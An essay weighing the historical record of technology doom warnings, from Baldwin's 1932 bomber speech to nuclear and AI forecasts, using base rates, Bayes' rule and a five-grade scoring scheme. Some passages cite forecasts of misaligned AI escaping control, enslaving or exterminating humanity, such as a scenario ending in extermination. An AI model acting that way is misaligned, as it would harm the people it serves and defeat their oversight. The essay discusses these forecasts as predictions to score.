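# The track record of claims that a technology is a turning point for civilization

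## What a turning-point claim says and how to score one

For about a century, politicians, scientists and writers have warned that a new technology has brought civilization to a point of decision. In a 1924 essay, Winston Churchill wrote that mankind had acquired "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination". *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) groups this essay with similar warnings from the 1920s by the novelist H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularized the idea of a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread fallout that would stay lethal for years. Nobody ever built one, as Ben Landau-Taylor notes in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), but the fear that a war would poison the whole planet lasted a decade or two. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the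 founders of modern AI research, left Google to warn about AI.

Anyone who weighs the warnings about AI has to decide how much the record of earlier warnings about technology should count. Some people think so many of those warnings failed that the latest should be discounted. Others think past warnings were often right, or led people to act in time, which makes the latest more credible. Still others think the earlier cases are too few, and too unlike AI, for a tally of them to settle much either way. All three views need a definition of which warnings to count and a rule for scoring each one.

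A turning-point claim combines three claims about a technology. The transformation claim is that it will change the course of civilization. The peril claim is that the outcome, which could be very good, could also be a catastrophe on the scale of a civilization. The urgency claim is that people must choose and act within a short time, stated or implied. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A technology may transform daily life without threatening anyone's survival, and a real danger may arrive decades later than the people who warned of it expected.

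A hazard warning is about an ordinary harm, such as a drug damaging the liver, so a good record with such warnings does not show that anyone can foresee a turning point for civilization. Moral panic is alarm about conduct, such as the fear that comic books will turn children into delinquents. The word "panic" also appears in writing about turning-point claims, where it can mislead because it describes people's fear whether or not they have cause for it. Harper calls the mood of the 1920s an extinction panic, but he also thinks that the nuclear fears of the Cold War had a real threat behind them.

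Turning-point claims more closely resemble religious prophecy. In a *Palladium* essay, Landau-Taylor compares modern fears with Christian millenarian movements, whose members expected the Last Judgment and then a permanent utopia, and he finds the psychological effects on believers remarkably similar. But millenarians expected Christ to end the age, while turning-point claims are about a dangerous technology that people built and whose future they can still decide.

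Popular belief in such claims seems to date from the years just after the First World War. Landau-Taylor finds no popular dread of technology in the early Industrial Revolution. Later in the nineteenth century, some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would end with it, but the public took almost no notice. His essay is a survey that doesn't count cases, but historians of the air scare give a similar date. Holman (2009), in *The Next War in the Air*, traces the theory of the "knock-out blow" to the First World War. The theory held that a sudden bombardment would force a country out of a war within days or weeks, and Holman finds that pacifists and militarists alike accepted it by the 1930s. The idea of devastation from the air was older, but the war gave it a mass audience. Overy (1992), in *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939*, mentions some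 forty years of science fiction on the subject.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The customer could study the plans or ask how long the builder's last twenty kitchens took. Those twenty kitchens are a reference class, the set of past cases to compare the new one with. If fifteen of them ran late, the base rate of lateness, or the share of the class that ran late, is 75 percent. A customer who forecasts from that figure and ignores the details of the new job is taking the outside view. Kitchen jobs are much alike, but people disagree about whether AI is similarly comparable to a bomber or a reactor.

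Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

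Suppose the odds of a kitchen fire on any given evening are 1 to 1,000, and a smoke alarm sounds on 90 percent of evenings with a fire and, because of burnt toast, on 3 percent of evenings without one. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 3, or 30. When the alarm sounds, the odds of a fire rise to 30 to 1,000, a probability of about 3 percent, so the alarm is almost certainly false but still worth checking.

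A turning-point claim resembles the alarm, and its likelihood ratio depends on two rates: how often prominent people warn about technologies that really do threaten civilization, and how often they warn about technologies that do not. If the rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and a warning should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. A list of failed warnings is not enough to establish the second rate, because it usually leaves out the harmless technologies that nobody worried about. Ten false alarms about twenty harmless technologies would be a rate of 50%, making the people who raise them nearly useless as detectors, while the same ten among two thousand would be a rate of only 0.5%.

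A forecaster also risks counting a warning twice. If the reference class is all new technologies, the base rate of catastrophe gives the prior odds, and the warning is evidence for updating them. If the class is technologies that prominent people warned about, the base rate already includes the effect of a warning, so multiplying by the warning's likelihood ratio would be a mistake.

### Five grades

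A base rate needs graded cases. Five grades cover what can happen to each part of a claim.

- Borne out: the thing foretold happened, at roughly the scale and time stated.
- Partly borne out: a substantial piece of it happened and another piece did not.
- Averted: the danger was real and action prevented it. Both halves need evidence of their own, since anyone whose forecast fails can say that the forecast saved the day.
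- Undecided: the time has not run out, or the condition has never occurred, as with forecasts of what an all-out nuclear war would do.
- False: the condition occurred or the time ran out, the thing did not happen, and no preventive action accounts for its absence.

### Stanley Baldwin and the bomber

Stanley Baldwin gave the last speech in the House of Commons debate on disarmament on 10 November 1932. He was a former prime minister and led the Conservatives, the largest party in the coalition government. Later writers usually quote only the same couple of lines from his speech, as the historian Brett Holman remarks on his site Airminded (2007), but the rest contains an argument.

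Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, said that in the first five minutes of the next war, any town within reach of an aerodrome could suffer bombing on a scale inconceivable in the last war. He argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to divide the sky into sectors of anything from ten to hundreds of cubic miles. If cloud and fog filled 100 cubic miles, no practicable number of fighters would have much chance of catching the odd aeroplane passing through. He famously concluded that "the bomber will always get through", and that the only defence was to kill more of the enemy's women and children, more quickly.

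Baldwin thought treaties against bombing would not help, because a desperate man uses whatever weapon he has. He wanted to abolish air forces altogether, but airliners could carry bombs too, so he asked the nations to study whether they could control civil aviation. He ended by telling the young that the decision was theirs, and that they should not blame the old when the next war came and European civilization was destroyed, "as it will be and by no force more than by that force". Clement Attlee, who opened the debate for Labour, had already said that civilization would be wiped out unless nations restrained air warfare, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

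Baldwin's speech fits the definition of a turning-point claim slightly awkwardly, because he said almost nothing about a good outcome except that it would avoid the bad one. The speech still contains all three parts of such a claim, but they get different grades.

His transformation claim, that air power would expose whole civilian populations to attack, proved correct. Bombing killed around 600,000 Europeans, according to *The Bombers and the Bombed* (Overy, 2013). *The Bombing War* (Stephenson, 2013), a review of Overy's work on the same campaigns, gives tolls of 353,000 in Germany, 60,595 in Britain, 53,601 in France and about 51,000 in the Soviet Union. In Hamburg, 18,474 people died in a single night in July 1943. Britain's toll was well above its losses to air raids in the First World War, according to the government history blog *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015).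 He was wrong only about the timing, since the mass attacks on London began a year into the war rather than five minutes into it.

The sentence about the bomber is a separate technical claim that links the transformation to the peril. It was a fair description of 1932, when large bombers could outperform the fighters sent to catch them, but fighter design caught up within a few years. Meanwhile, an official who reviewed Britain's research on air defence found little beyond acoustic mirrors and barrage balloons. He warned his director that without new help from science the country would probably lose any war that began within ten years. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, the director responded within five months by setting up a scientific committee under the chemist Henry Tizard, which guided the search for early warning of raids. The RAF commander Sholto Douglas,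 quoted in the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, later thought that Britain might never have won the Battle of Britain without its radar chain. Some of the pessimism about air defence therefore helped to improve it. Enough bombers still got through to drop about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom, so "partly borne out" seems the fair grade.

The peril claim is false. Baldwin gave a test of what he meant by the end of civilization. Overy records that in 1936, as prime minister, Baldwin predicted that maddened peoples would wipe out every government in Europe and leave anarchy from end to end. Many European governments did fall in the war, but mostly to invading armies rather than their own bombed citizens. Stephenson reports that the expected collapse of morale and civil order did not occur, except perhaps in Italy. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about seven percent of Europe's people, roughly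 the same share as the Thirty Years' War. He also estimates that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths.

Baldwin's error was also the error of the British state, which had tried to put numbers on the danger. Titmuss (1950), in *Arithmetic of Stress*, a chapter of the official history of the war, set the forecasts against the event:

| | Pre-war forecast | Event |
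|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

The casualty forecasts multiplied the expected tonnage of German bombs by a number of casualties per ton. In *The Expected Consequences*, an earlier chapter, Titmuss describes how the Air Staff in 1924 took a figure of fifty per ton from a handful of raids in 1917 and 1918. Departments applied it to ever larger estimates of German tonnage, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where it came from. After reports from Barcelona that 42 tons of bombs had caused some 3,000 casualties in March 1938,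 the figure rose to 72. The Home Office considered mass burials, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. A committee of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. But the planners underestimated homelessness, because each ton of bombs damaged more housing than they had allowed for. The raids drove thirty-five people from their homes for every civilian they killed.

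Shelters and evacuation certainly saved lives, but Titmuss thought they explained only part of why the predicted catastrophe didn't happen. He attributed the rest to causes such as uncritical use of thin evidence and overestimates of German air strength. The ban on poison gas is a better candidate for action that averted a predicted harm. Baldwin expected the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas, to fail under the strain of war, but armies did not use chemical weapons on Europe's battlefields. Harper treats the protocol as an example of useful action, though fear of retaliation may explain the restraint just as well. Even if the protocol deserves the credit, it prevented only the use of gas, and the air war still happened.

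Urgency is the hardest part to grade, because Baldwin was vague about it. He did not expect another great war "just yet", and he thought even an inquiry into civil aviation would take a long time. The Spectator (1932) admired the speech but complained that he had left both ends of its practical argument unresolved. Churchill told the Commons the following March that the speech had aroused alarm without offering guidance or a solution, according to a newspaper report, *Discussion in the House of Commons*. By 1934, as Holman found in Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), nobody in the House disputed that the bomber would get through. Baldwin concluded that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour concluded that such an arms race was futile.

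On a generous reading, the urgency claim was that governments had to deal with air power before the next war. They had less than seven years. The disarmament talks at Geneva failed in 1934, an aerial arms race followed, and the bombers were ready when war came. Baldwin was right that the chance to act would not last, but wrong about the consequences of missing it, so the best grade is "partly borne out". The speech is also an unusually clean test of the peril claim, because the war he had set as his condition broke out and nobody had adopted his remedy. His defenders therefore cannot say that civilization survived because the world listened to him.

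People who cite the speech can therefore reach opposite verdicts without getting a fact wrong. Spaight (1944), in *Bombing Vindicated*, argued that almost every major proposition in it would be closer to the truth if reversed. He was a wartime advocate of bombing, and he was thinking of Baldwin's hope of abolishing air forces and of the fact that civilization had survived the raids. Someone in Hamburg who remembered only the passage about towns and aerodromes would have called the speech a good forecast. Anyone who gives each speech a single score has to choose between these verdicts, and Baldwin's most consequential prediction, the one about civilization, failed.

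## The view that the record counts against AI warnings

Baldwin's prediction about civilization failed, and several writers argue that nearly every prediction like it has failed too. They conclude that the warnings about AI will probably prove wrong. Some of them only count past predictions, while others also offer a theory of why people so readily believe in technological doom.

### A success rate of zero

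The simplest version appeared in 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many members worry about AI. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a member called taw asked why so many others there believed in the singularity, a point at which machines more intelligent than people would abruptly transform the world. According to taw, this belonged to a huge class of beliefs in "coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which had a consistent success rate of zero. Anyone who disagreed could look for a class in which such things were probable, or explain why the record of similar beliefs is a poor guide here and yet people can still predict the result. But taw doubted that either would work and thought the singularity very unlikely.

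A commenter called Roko explained that this sort of reasoning works because things that share visible features tend to share hidden ones, and the hidden ones determine how they turn out. Another commenter, Larks, gave examples of its success, noting that people have repeatedly feared that growth would stop because coal or food was running out. Anyone who ignored the details and expected the economy to keep growing at 2 or 3 percent a year would have been right.

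*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology should start there. But under Bayes' rule, a forecaster who started from exactly zero could never raise that estimate, whatever the evidence.

taw meant something more reasonable. The argument gives chances rather than certainties, taw told a critic, and the chance depends on the size of the class. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, shows how. After *n* cases with no success, it puts the probability of success in the next case at 1 in *n* + 2. Ten failures give 1 in 12, and two hundred give about 1 in 200. taw added that the cases are almost never independent, which makes the real figure hard to work out. If two hundred prophecies all descend from a few religious traditions, they may be worth only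 a few cases.

The result also depends heavily on which reference class is chosen, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked that choice in the comments as "Reference Class Tennis". *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022), like taw, compared the expected arrival of superintelligent AI to religious claims that an apocalypse is near. Believers in AI can answer that a god and a computer program have little in common. More recent versions of the argument mostly avoid this reply by using failed claims from the industrial age.

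### From "possible" to "soon"

Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium has the fullest of these versions. He thinks that every popular fear of technological apocalypse goes through much the same life cycle:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough. Their logic is usually sound. Running out of coal in the 1860s, for example, really would have shut down industry.
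2. Some of them argue that it could happen within a decade or two. This takes looser arguments and poorly justified assumptions, though the careful ones call their scenario only a model.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats.
4. After twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest. Nobody has refuted the core argument, but people are tired of waiting.

Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is to go from saying that a catastrophe is possible to saying that it will happen soon. His example is the zoologist Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularized the theory that overpopulation would bring mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. Landau-Taylor sees the same mistake in the case for AI doom. The idea that artificial beings might rise up against people goes back at least to a play of 1920, and he says Yudkowsky and his allies added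 respectable-sounding arguments that it would happen soon. He points to a long 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive. To simplify the analysis, she assumed a path that she called "relatively unrealistic". Landau-Taylor thinks that without such assumptions and calculations, the case rests only on the feeling among a group of well-read experts that the end is near.

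The leap is a weakness in many old warnings, but the last stage of the life cycle makes the record harder to use. If people drop a fear because they are bored with it, its disappearance is not evidence that the danger was imaginary. One of Landau-Taylor's examples, industrial pollution, looks like a danger that governments averted. He says industry solved the problem, but also that most wealthy countries ordered the clean-up during the 1970s.

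### The track-record argument

Put as premises, the argument from past failures goes like this:

1. For about a century, prominent people have claimed that some technology would soon destroy civilization.
2. All or nearly all of those claims were false.
3. The warnings about AI resemble them in the ways that matter.
4. A new claim should start with roughly the success rate of the claims it resembles.
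5. Therefore the warnings about AI should start with a very low probability, and only strong evidence specific to AI should raise it.

Hardly anyone disputes that there have been many warnings, but the evidence that nearly all of them were false consists mostly of lists. The list in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, by the political scientist Mueller (2026), starts with Baldwin and continues through Cold War predictions of nuclear war to alarm about the rise of Japan, the rise of China, and terrorism. The last three aren't technologies in the relevant sense. Mueller also agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented some of the disasters on his list, the warnings about them were not false.

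*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey's 2023 article for Reason, includes some predictions with dates, which makes them easier to grade. Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to die of famine in the 1970s. S. Dillon Ripley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast in 1970 that three quarters of all living animal species would be extinct before 2000. These clear failures by eminent people should make anyone wary of confident experts. But the predictions are about population and wildlife, so they belong in the record of claims about technology only if it covers the side effects of industry as well as new inventions.

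The economist Miron (2026), in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, draws a similar lesson from six examples, but only two of them are false alarms: a nuclear warning by Einstein's committee of scientists and the fear in the 1960s that automation would cause mass unemployment. In the other four, people underestimated a technology. In 1977 the computer executive Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, and in 2007 Steve Ballmer of Microsoft gave the iPhone no chance of a significant market share. Miron says his examples show that catastrophic predictions overestimate harm, but these four suggest that experts also make the opposite mistake about the transformation claim, by underestimating how much change a technology will bring.

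James Lewis, a technology analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calling AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. One of his examples is a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. Covid-19 arrived within months and, by Lewis's own figure, killed seven million people in three years, so the prediction was exaggerated but partly right. Lewis also says that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, which is at least one large exception to his claim that the panics were all wrong.

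The best-known collection of past alarms is the Pessimists Archive, a project by the writer Louis Anslow. It aims to remind people of the hysteria that often greets new technologies, according to Freethink's *Louis Anslow*. The Archive displays endorsements from the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who cite it against fears about AI. Ng lists electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio among the inventions that once caused alarm. Much of this material is about hazard warnings and moral panics, since few people can have thought that bicycles would end civilization. The Archive also looks for alarms rather than sampling technologies, so it can't show how often such warnings were right.

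Some of Pessimists Archive's articles deal with AI directly. One of them, *The Original AI Doomer*, is about Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In a 1959 speech, Wiener recalled that the writer Samuel Butler had predicted in the 1860s that machines would come to rule over people. He admitted that this had not happened but thought the danger was now greater because machines had advanced so quickly. *The Original AI Doomer* notes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true either, and that people are again saying that this time is different. Still, Wiener's warning about the dominance of machines was conditional. He said the catastrophe would come nearer if machines grew more capable, and he gave no date, so the warning's grade is "undecided".

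McKenzie (2023), also writing for the Archive, compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* Both predicted mass death with great confidence and, he says, had too much of their reputation at stake to admit a mistake. He also argues that belief in Ehrlich's theory caused harm through forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. This similarity between the two men is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since a theory about food supply can be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI.

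### The motive argument

Many of the same writers also argue that people raise alarms for reasons that have nothing to do with danger. This is a separate argument, with premises of its own:

1. People tell and believe stories of doom because the public wants them and because they bring attention, money or influence.
2. These rewards are much the same whether or not the danger is real.
3. So people warn about harmless technologies about as readily as about dangerous ones.
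4. Therefore a warning is hardly any evidence of danger.

Landau-Taylor says that the demand for techno-apocalypses far exceeds the supply. He notes that engineered pandemics and "gray goo", a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines, never frightened the public much. He thinks this is partly because they fit less neatly into a story about industrial civilization destroying itself through hubris, and partly because the most competent activists chose other causes. If he is right, public fear of a technology depends more on the story told about it than on how dangerous it is.

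Others emphasize different motives. Lewis blames the competition for attention, because frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones. The science writer Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry, which he thinks has set the terms of the debate and cultivated a myth of its own genius. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The blogger Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that the researchers are sincere but suspects that they get a perverse pleasure from the apocalypse.

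Even if all of this is true, the motive argument supports a weaker conclusion than the track-record argument. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't lower the odds of danger, so someone who fears AI on technical grounds can agree that the headlines are worthless as evidence and still worry. A sceptic also shouldn't discount AI warnings once for the record of false alarms and again for the motives behind them, because the motives are supposed to explain the false alarms.

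The argument is also stronger against popular fear than against the experts whose warnings start it. Public demand and attention mostly affect a story as journalists and activists spread it, and Landau-Taylor thinks the experts' original reasoning is usually sound as far as it goes.

### What the sceptics concede

Miron allows that this time might be different, though he would bet against it, as would nearly everyone he criticizes. He cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years, and a person who believes that estimate should also bet on survival at even odds. Miron and the people he criticizes disagree about whether the chance is large enough to act on, and he has too few examples to show whether it is.

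Landau-Taylor concedes that industrial technology may destroy civilization at some point and that its power to destroy increases over time. He therefore advises people to judge each prediction on its technical merits and to insist on an argument with no missing steps. On this view, the record is a reason to demand better evidence, but not to dismiss a prediction without examining the evidence for it. His point about destructive power also makes the tally weaker evidence, because a rate based on decades of less powerful technology may be too low for the decades ahead.

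### Whether a 10 percent forecast can be wrong

Several sceptics complain that modern forecasters of doom make predictions that cannot be refuted. Mueller recalls that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear war, and lost credibility as the years passed without one. Today's forecasters are more careful. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Mueller jokes that if people are still here in ten years, such forecasters can say they were "90 percent right". Landau-Taylor observes that writers who speak only of possible scenarios are "never publicly proven wrong".

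Mueller is right about a single forecast. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance this decade and another gives it 0.1 percent. The first person therefore expects a safe decade with 90 percent probability and the second with 99.9 percent. If the decade passes safely, the likelihood ratio is only 1.11 in favour of the second person, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

The test is much stronger with many forecasts. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they call 10 percent likely happen. If someone gives 10 percent to each of fifty independent events, and their figures are right, the chance that none happens is about half a percent. If a rival who said 0.1 percent each time is right, the chance is about 95 percent. So if none of the events happens, the evidence favours the rival by about 185 to 1.

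Forecasting tournaments put this into practice by using specific questions with deadlines and clearly verifiable outcomes, and by grading the answers with Brier scores, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). For yes-or-no questions, the score is usually the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does.

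Nobody can collect a large sample of independent forecasts of human extinction, and no one would survive to score a correct one, but forecasters can be tested on smaller questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of their shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. This is the opposite of the error that sceptics expect, but it concerns the speed of AI progress rather than its danger, and someone who predicts test scores well may still predict catastrophes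 badly.

Some estimates of the danger may be too unstable to test in this way. Landau-Taylor sees no value in Katja Grace's surveys, which ask AI researchers when superhuman AI will arrive. Her team conceded in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that these experts show signs of forecasting inaccurately, though the average of many noisy guesses can still be useful. The paper also cites a study of college graduates whose estimates of the existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

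McKenzie wants to know the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. He takes the idea from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich. Brand asked how many years the world has to go without ending before people doubt their reason for expecting it to end. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates, according to Landau-Taylor, so the complaint is fair in his case.

Other forecasters have given dates. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 put the chance at perhaps 20 percent that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Many of those outcomes would leave survivors who could check the forecast. If Shlegeris made the same forecast every year for ten years, his figures would imply about an 11 percent chance that none of those outcomes occurred in that time.

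*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has one version that ends with AI exterminating humanity. Its authors thought 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, though their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, pointed out that 2027 was then only about six weeks away. If 2032 ends without such a machine, all of those medians will have been too early.

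## The view that past warnings were often right

Although civilization has survived, some people who worry about AI argue that many of the warnings people now laugh at came true on a smaller scale or more slowly than predicted. Others argue that the first serious warning about a technology that could end civilization, the one about nuclear weapons, was correct and still is.

### Coffeehouses, looms and books

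The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. People did once think that coffeehouses would destroy the social order. In December 1675 Charles II ordered every coffeehouse in England to close because customers used them to spread false reports about his government, but he gave up within two weeks. Defenders of such warnings conclude from events in France that coffeehouses really did foster revolution. On 12 July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café. Two days later Parisians stormed the Bastille, and within a few years France had executed its king.

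The prediction looks weaker on closer examination. The revolution came more than a century after Charles's order and in a different country, while England kept its monarchy. France in 1789 also had a bankrupt government and expensive bread, and an angry crowd could have met somewhere else. People who warn about social decline often mistake a sign of a trend for its cause, and the café may have been only the place where people showed the discontent they already felt. Even if coffee was partly responsible, the revolution ended a regime rather than a civilization. The fair grades are "partly borne out" for the transformation claim and "false" for the peril claim.

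Textile machinery supports this view better. The Luddites, who broke machines in English workshops from 1811, feared for their livelihoods, and by the middle of the century power looms had displaced most of Britain's handloom weavers. The workers were right about their own trades, but anyone who expected machines to end work in general was wrong, since the mills hired many people.

The oldest example is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. The king was partly right, since few educated people can now recite an epic poem from memory. But he overlooked the benefits of writing, such as preserving works like the *Phaedrus* for later readers.

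Whether these changes count as harm depends partly on the values used to judge them. An ancient Greek who loved recitation might find modern life impoverished and conclude that the warning was entirely right. Most modern readers would say that the benefits of writing outweighed the losses, and even people who defend the old warnings tend to agree.

Critics object that these are social changes, not catastrophes, and that the defenders chose them selectively. Failed warnings are just as easy to pick. In the 1980s, for example, parents wrongly feared that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead their children to Satanism. The critics add that sceptics claim only that people tend to overestimate the harm technology does, not that it does none, and that testing this claim would require an unbiased sample. The sociologist Allan Mazur and the researcher Steffen Foss Hansen have made more systematic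 counts, though of hazard warnings.

Defenders of this view can reasonably reply that they only want to correct the impression that doomsayers are always wrong, and that a few good counterexamples are enough to do so. These examples weaken the case made by collections like the Pessimists Archive, which can lead readers to assume that an alarm was silly because the technology is now familiar. They don't affect the LessWrong argument about a success rate of zero, because that argument was about predictions of a new world, and nobody expected the power loom to bring one.

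The old warnings therefore lend some support to the transformation claim about AI, because people who fear a technology often see correctly that it will change how others live, sometimes before its enthusiasts do. Like correct hazard warnings, they don't support the peril claim. They don't support the urgency claim either, since most of the changes took decades or longer.

### The time of perils

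According to Torres's *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026), virtually everyone believed for nearly all of Western history that humanity was indestructible. Nuclear weapons made that belief much harder to hold. To describe the change, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined the same history on many planets, where intelligent creatures evolve, discover science and soon acquire the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

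In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) thought the Earth had reached this stage and that it would last a few centuries. He pointed out how unusual that made the present. The planet is 4.5 billion years old, so a visitor arriving at a random moment in its history would have a less than 1 in 10 million chance of landing in a period of 450 years or less.

The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely, humanity would survive this period and could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill (2020) collects these remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and notes that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. MacAskill thinks the claim is probably false.

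Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, makes the fullest case in *The Precipice* (2020). He dates a new age of humanity from the first atomic explosion in 1945, when he thinks the danger from people's own power first exceeded the danger from nature. Since then, he writes, their power has grown quickly while their wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Engineered diseases and advanced AI belong to the same period and may be much more dangerous than the bomb.

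If Ord is right, the warnings since 1945 should be counted as one continuing warning rather than a long series of separate failures. That warning was right at the start and has become more serious as people have built more dangerous technologies, and another decade without a catastrophe would be little evidence against it.

Ord accepts much of the sceptics' evidence. He quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who in 1830 answered people who thought society had reached a turning point and seen its best days that "so said all before us, and with just as much apparent reason". Ord agrees that such people have a poor record, and that anyone who expects progress to stop should explain why. But his own claim is about the chance of a sudden disaster, which can rise even while incomes and life expectancy rise for two centuries, because a graph of average progress does not show a disaster that hasn't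 happened yet.

The weak point of this view is its premise that the nuclear warning was correct. The prediction that an all-out nuclear war would end civilization is still "undecided". Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis are good evidence that a war could have happened, but not of what it would have done. Parfit said in a 2015 talk that nuclear war was probably not one of the ways human history might soon end. Ord also gave that outcome a low probability. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said that scientists knew of no way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction, and had no solid account of how it could end civilization permanently.

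This does not make the nuclear warning false. Ord is writing about existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. He leaves out disasters from which people would eventually recover, even a new dark age. A war that killed billions and left the survivors to rebuild over centuries would not meet his definition, but it would be a civilizational catastrophe and so would satisfy an ordinary peril claim. The nuclear warning is strongest as a claim about that kind of war, and in that form it supports claims that AI could do terrible damage more than claims that it could kill everyone.

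### Ord's estimates

Ord's book gives his personal estimates of the chance that each risk causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses several of these estimates, and the 2024 talk reviews four of the largest risks.

| Risk | Estimate in 2020 | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
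| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Not reviewed |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | Not reviewed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Not reviewed |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Not reviewed |
| Total | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

Ord broke down the figure for AI in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He gave a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that they would lose control of their future if they did. Multiplying the two gives 10 percent. Someone who now considers the first step almost certain and agrees with Ord about the second should put the danger at nearly 20 percent.

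In 2024 Ord declined to give new risk estimates because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for disarmament work. For AI, he considered the race between large companies bad, the new interest from governments good, and the effects of the shift from game-playing systems to language models mixed.

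His reasons for lowering his estimate of the climate risk are useful for scoring any warning. He lowered it partly because people had cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and partly because of better evidence that the climate is unlikely to respond as strongly as the worst forecasts assumed. Only the emissions cuts count towards the grade "averted".

Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The post on his estimates calls even that surprisingly confident and suggests that some of the estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also says it is unclear which kinds of AI disaster the 1 in 10 estimate covers. The economist Tim Harford objects more broadly in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), mocking people who respond to a hopelessly tangled question by making up a number.

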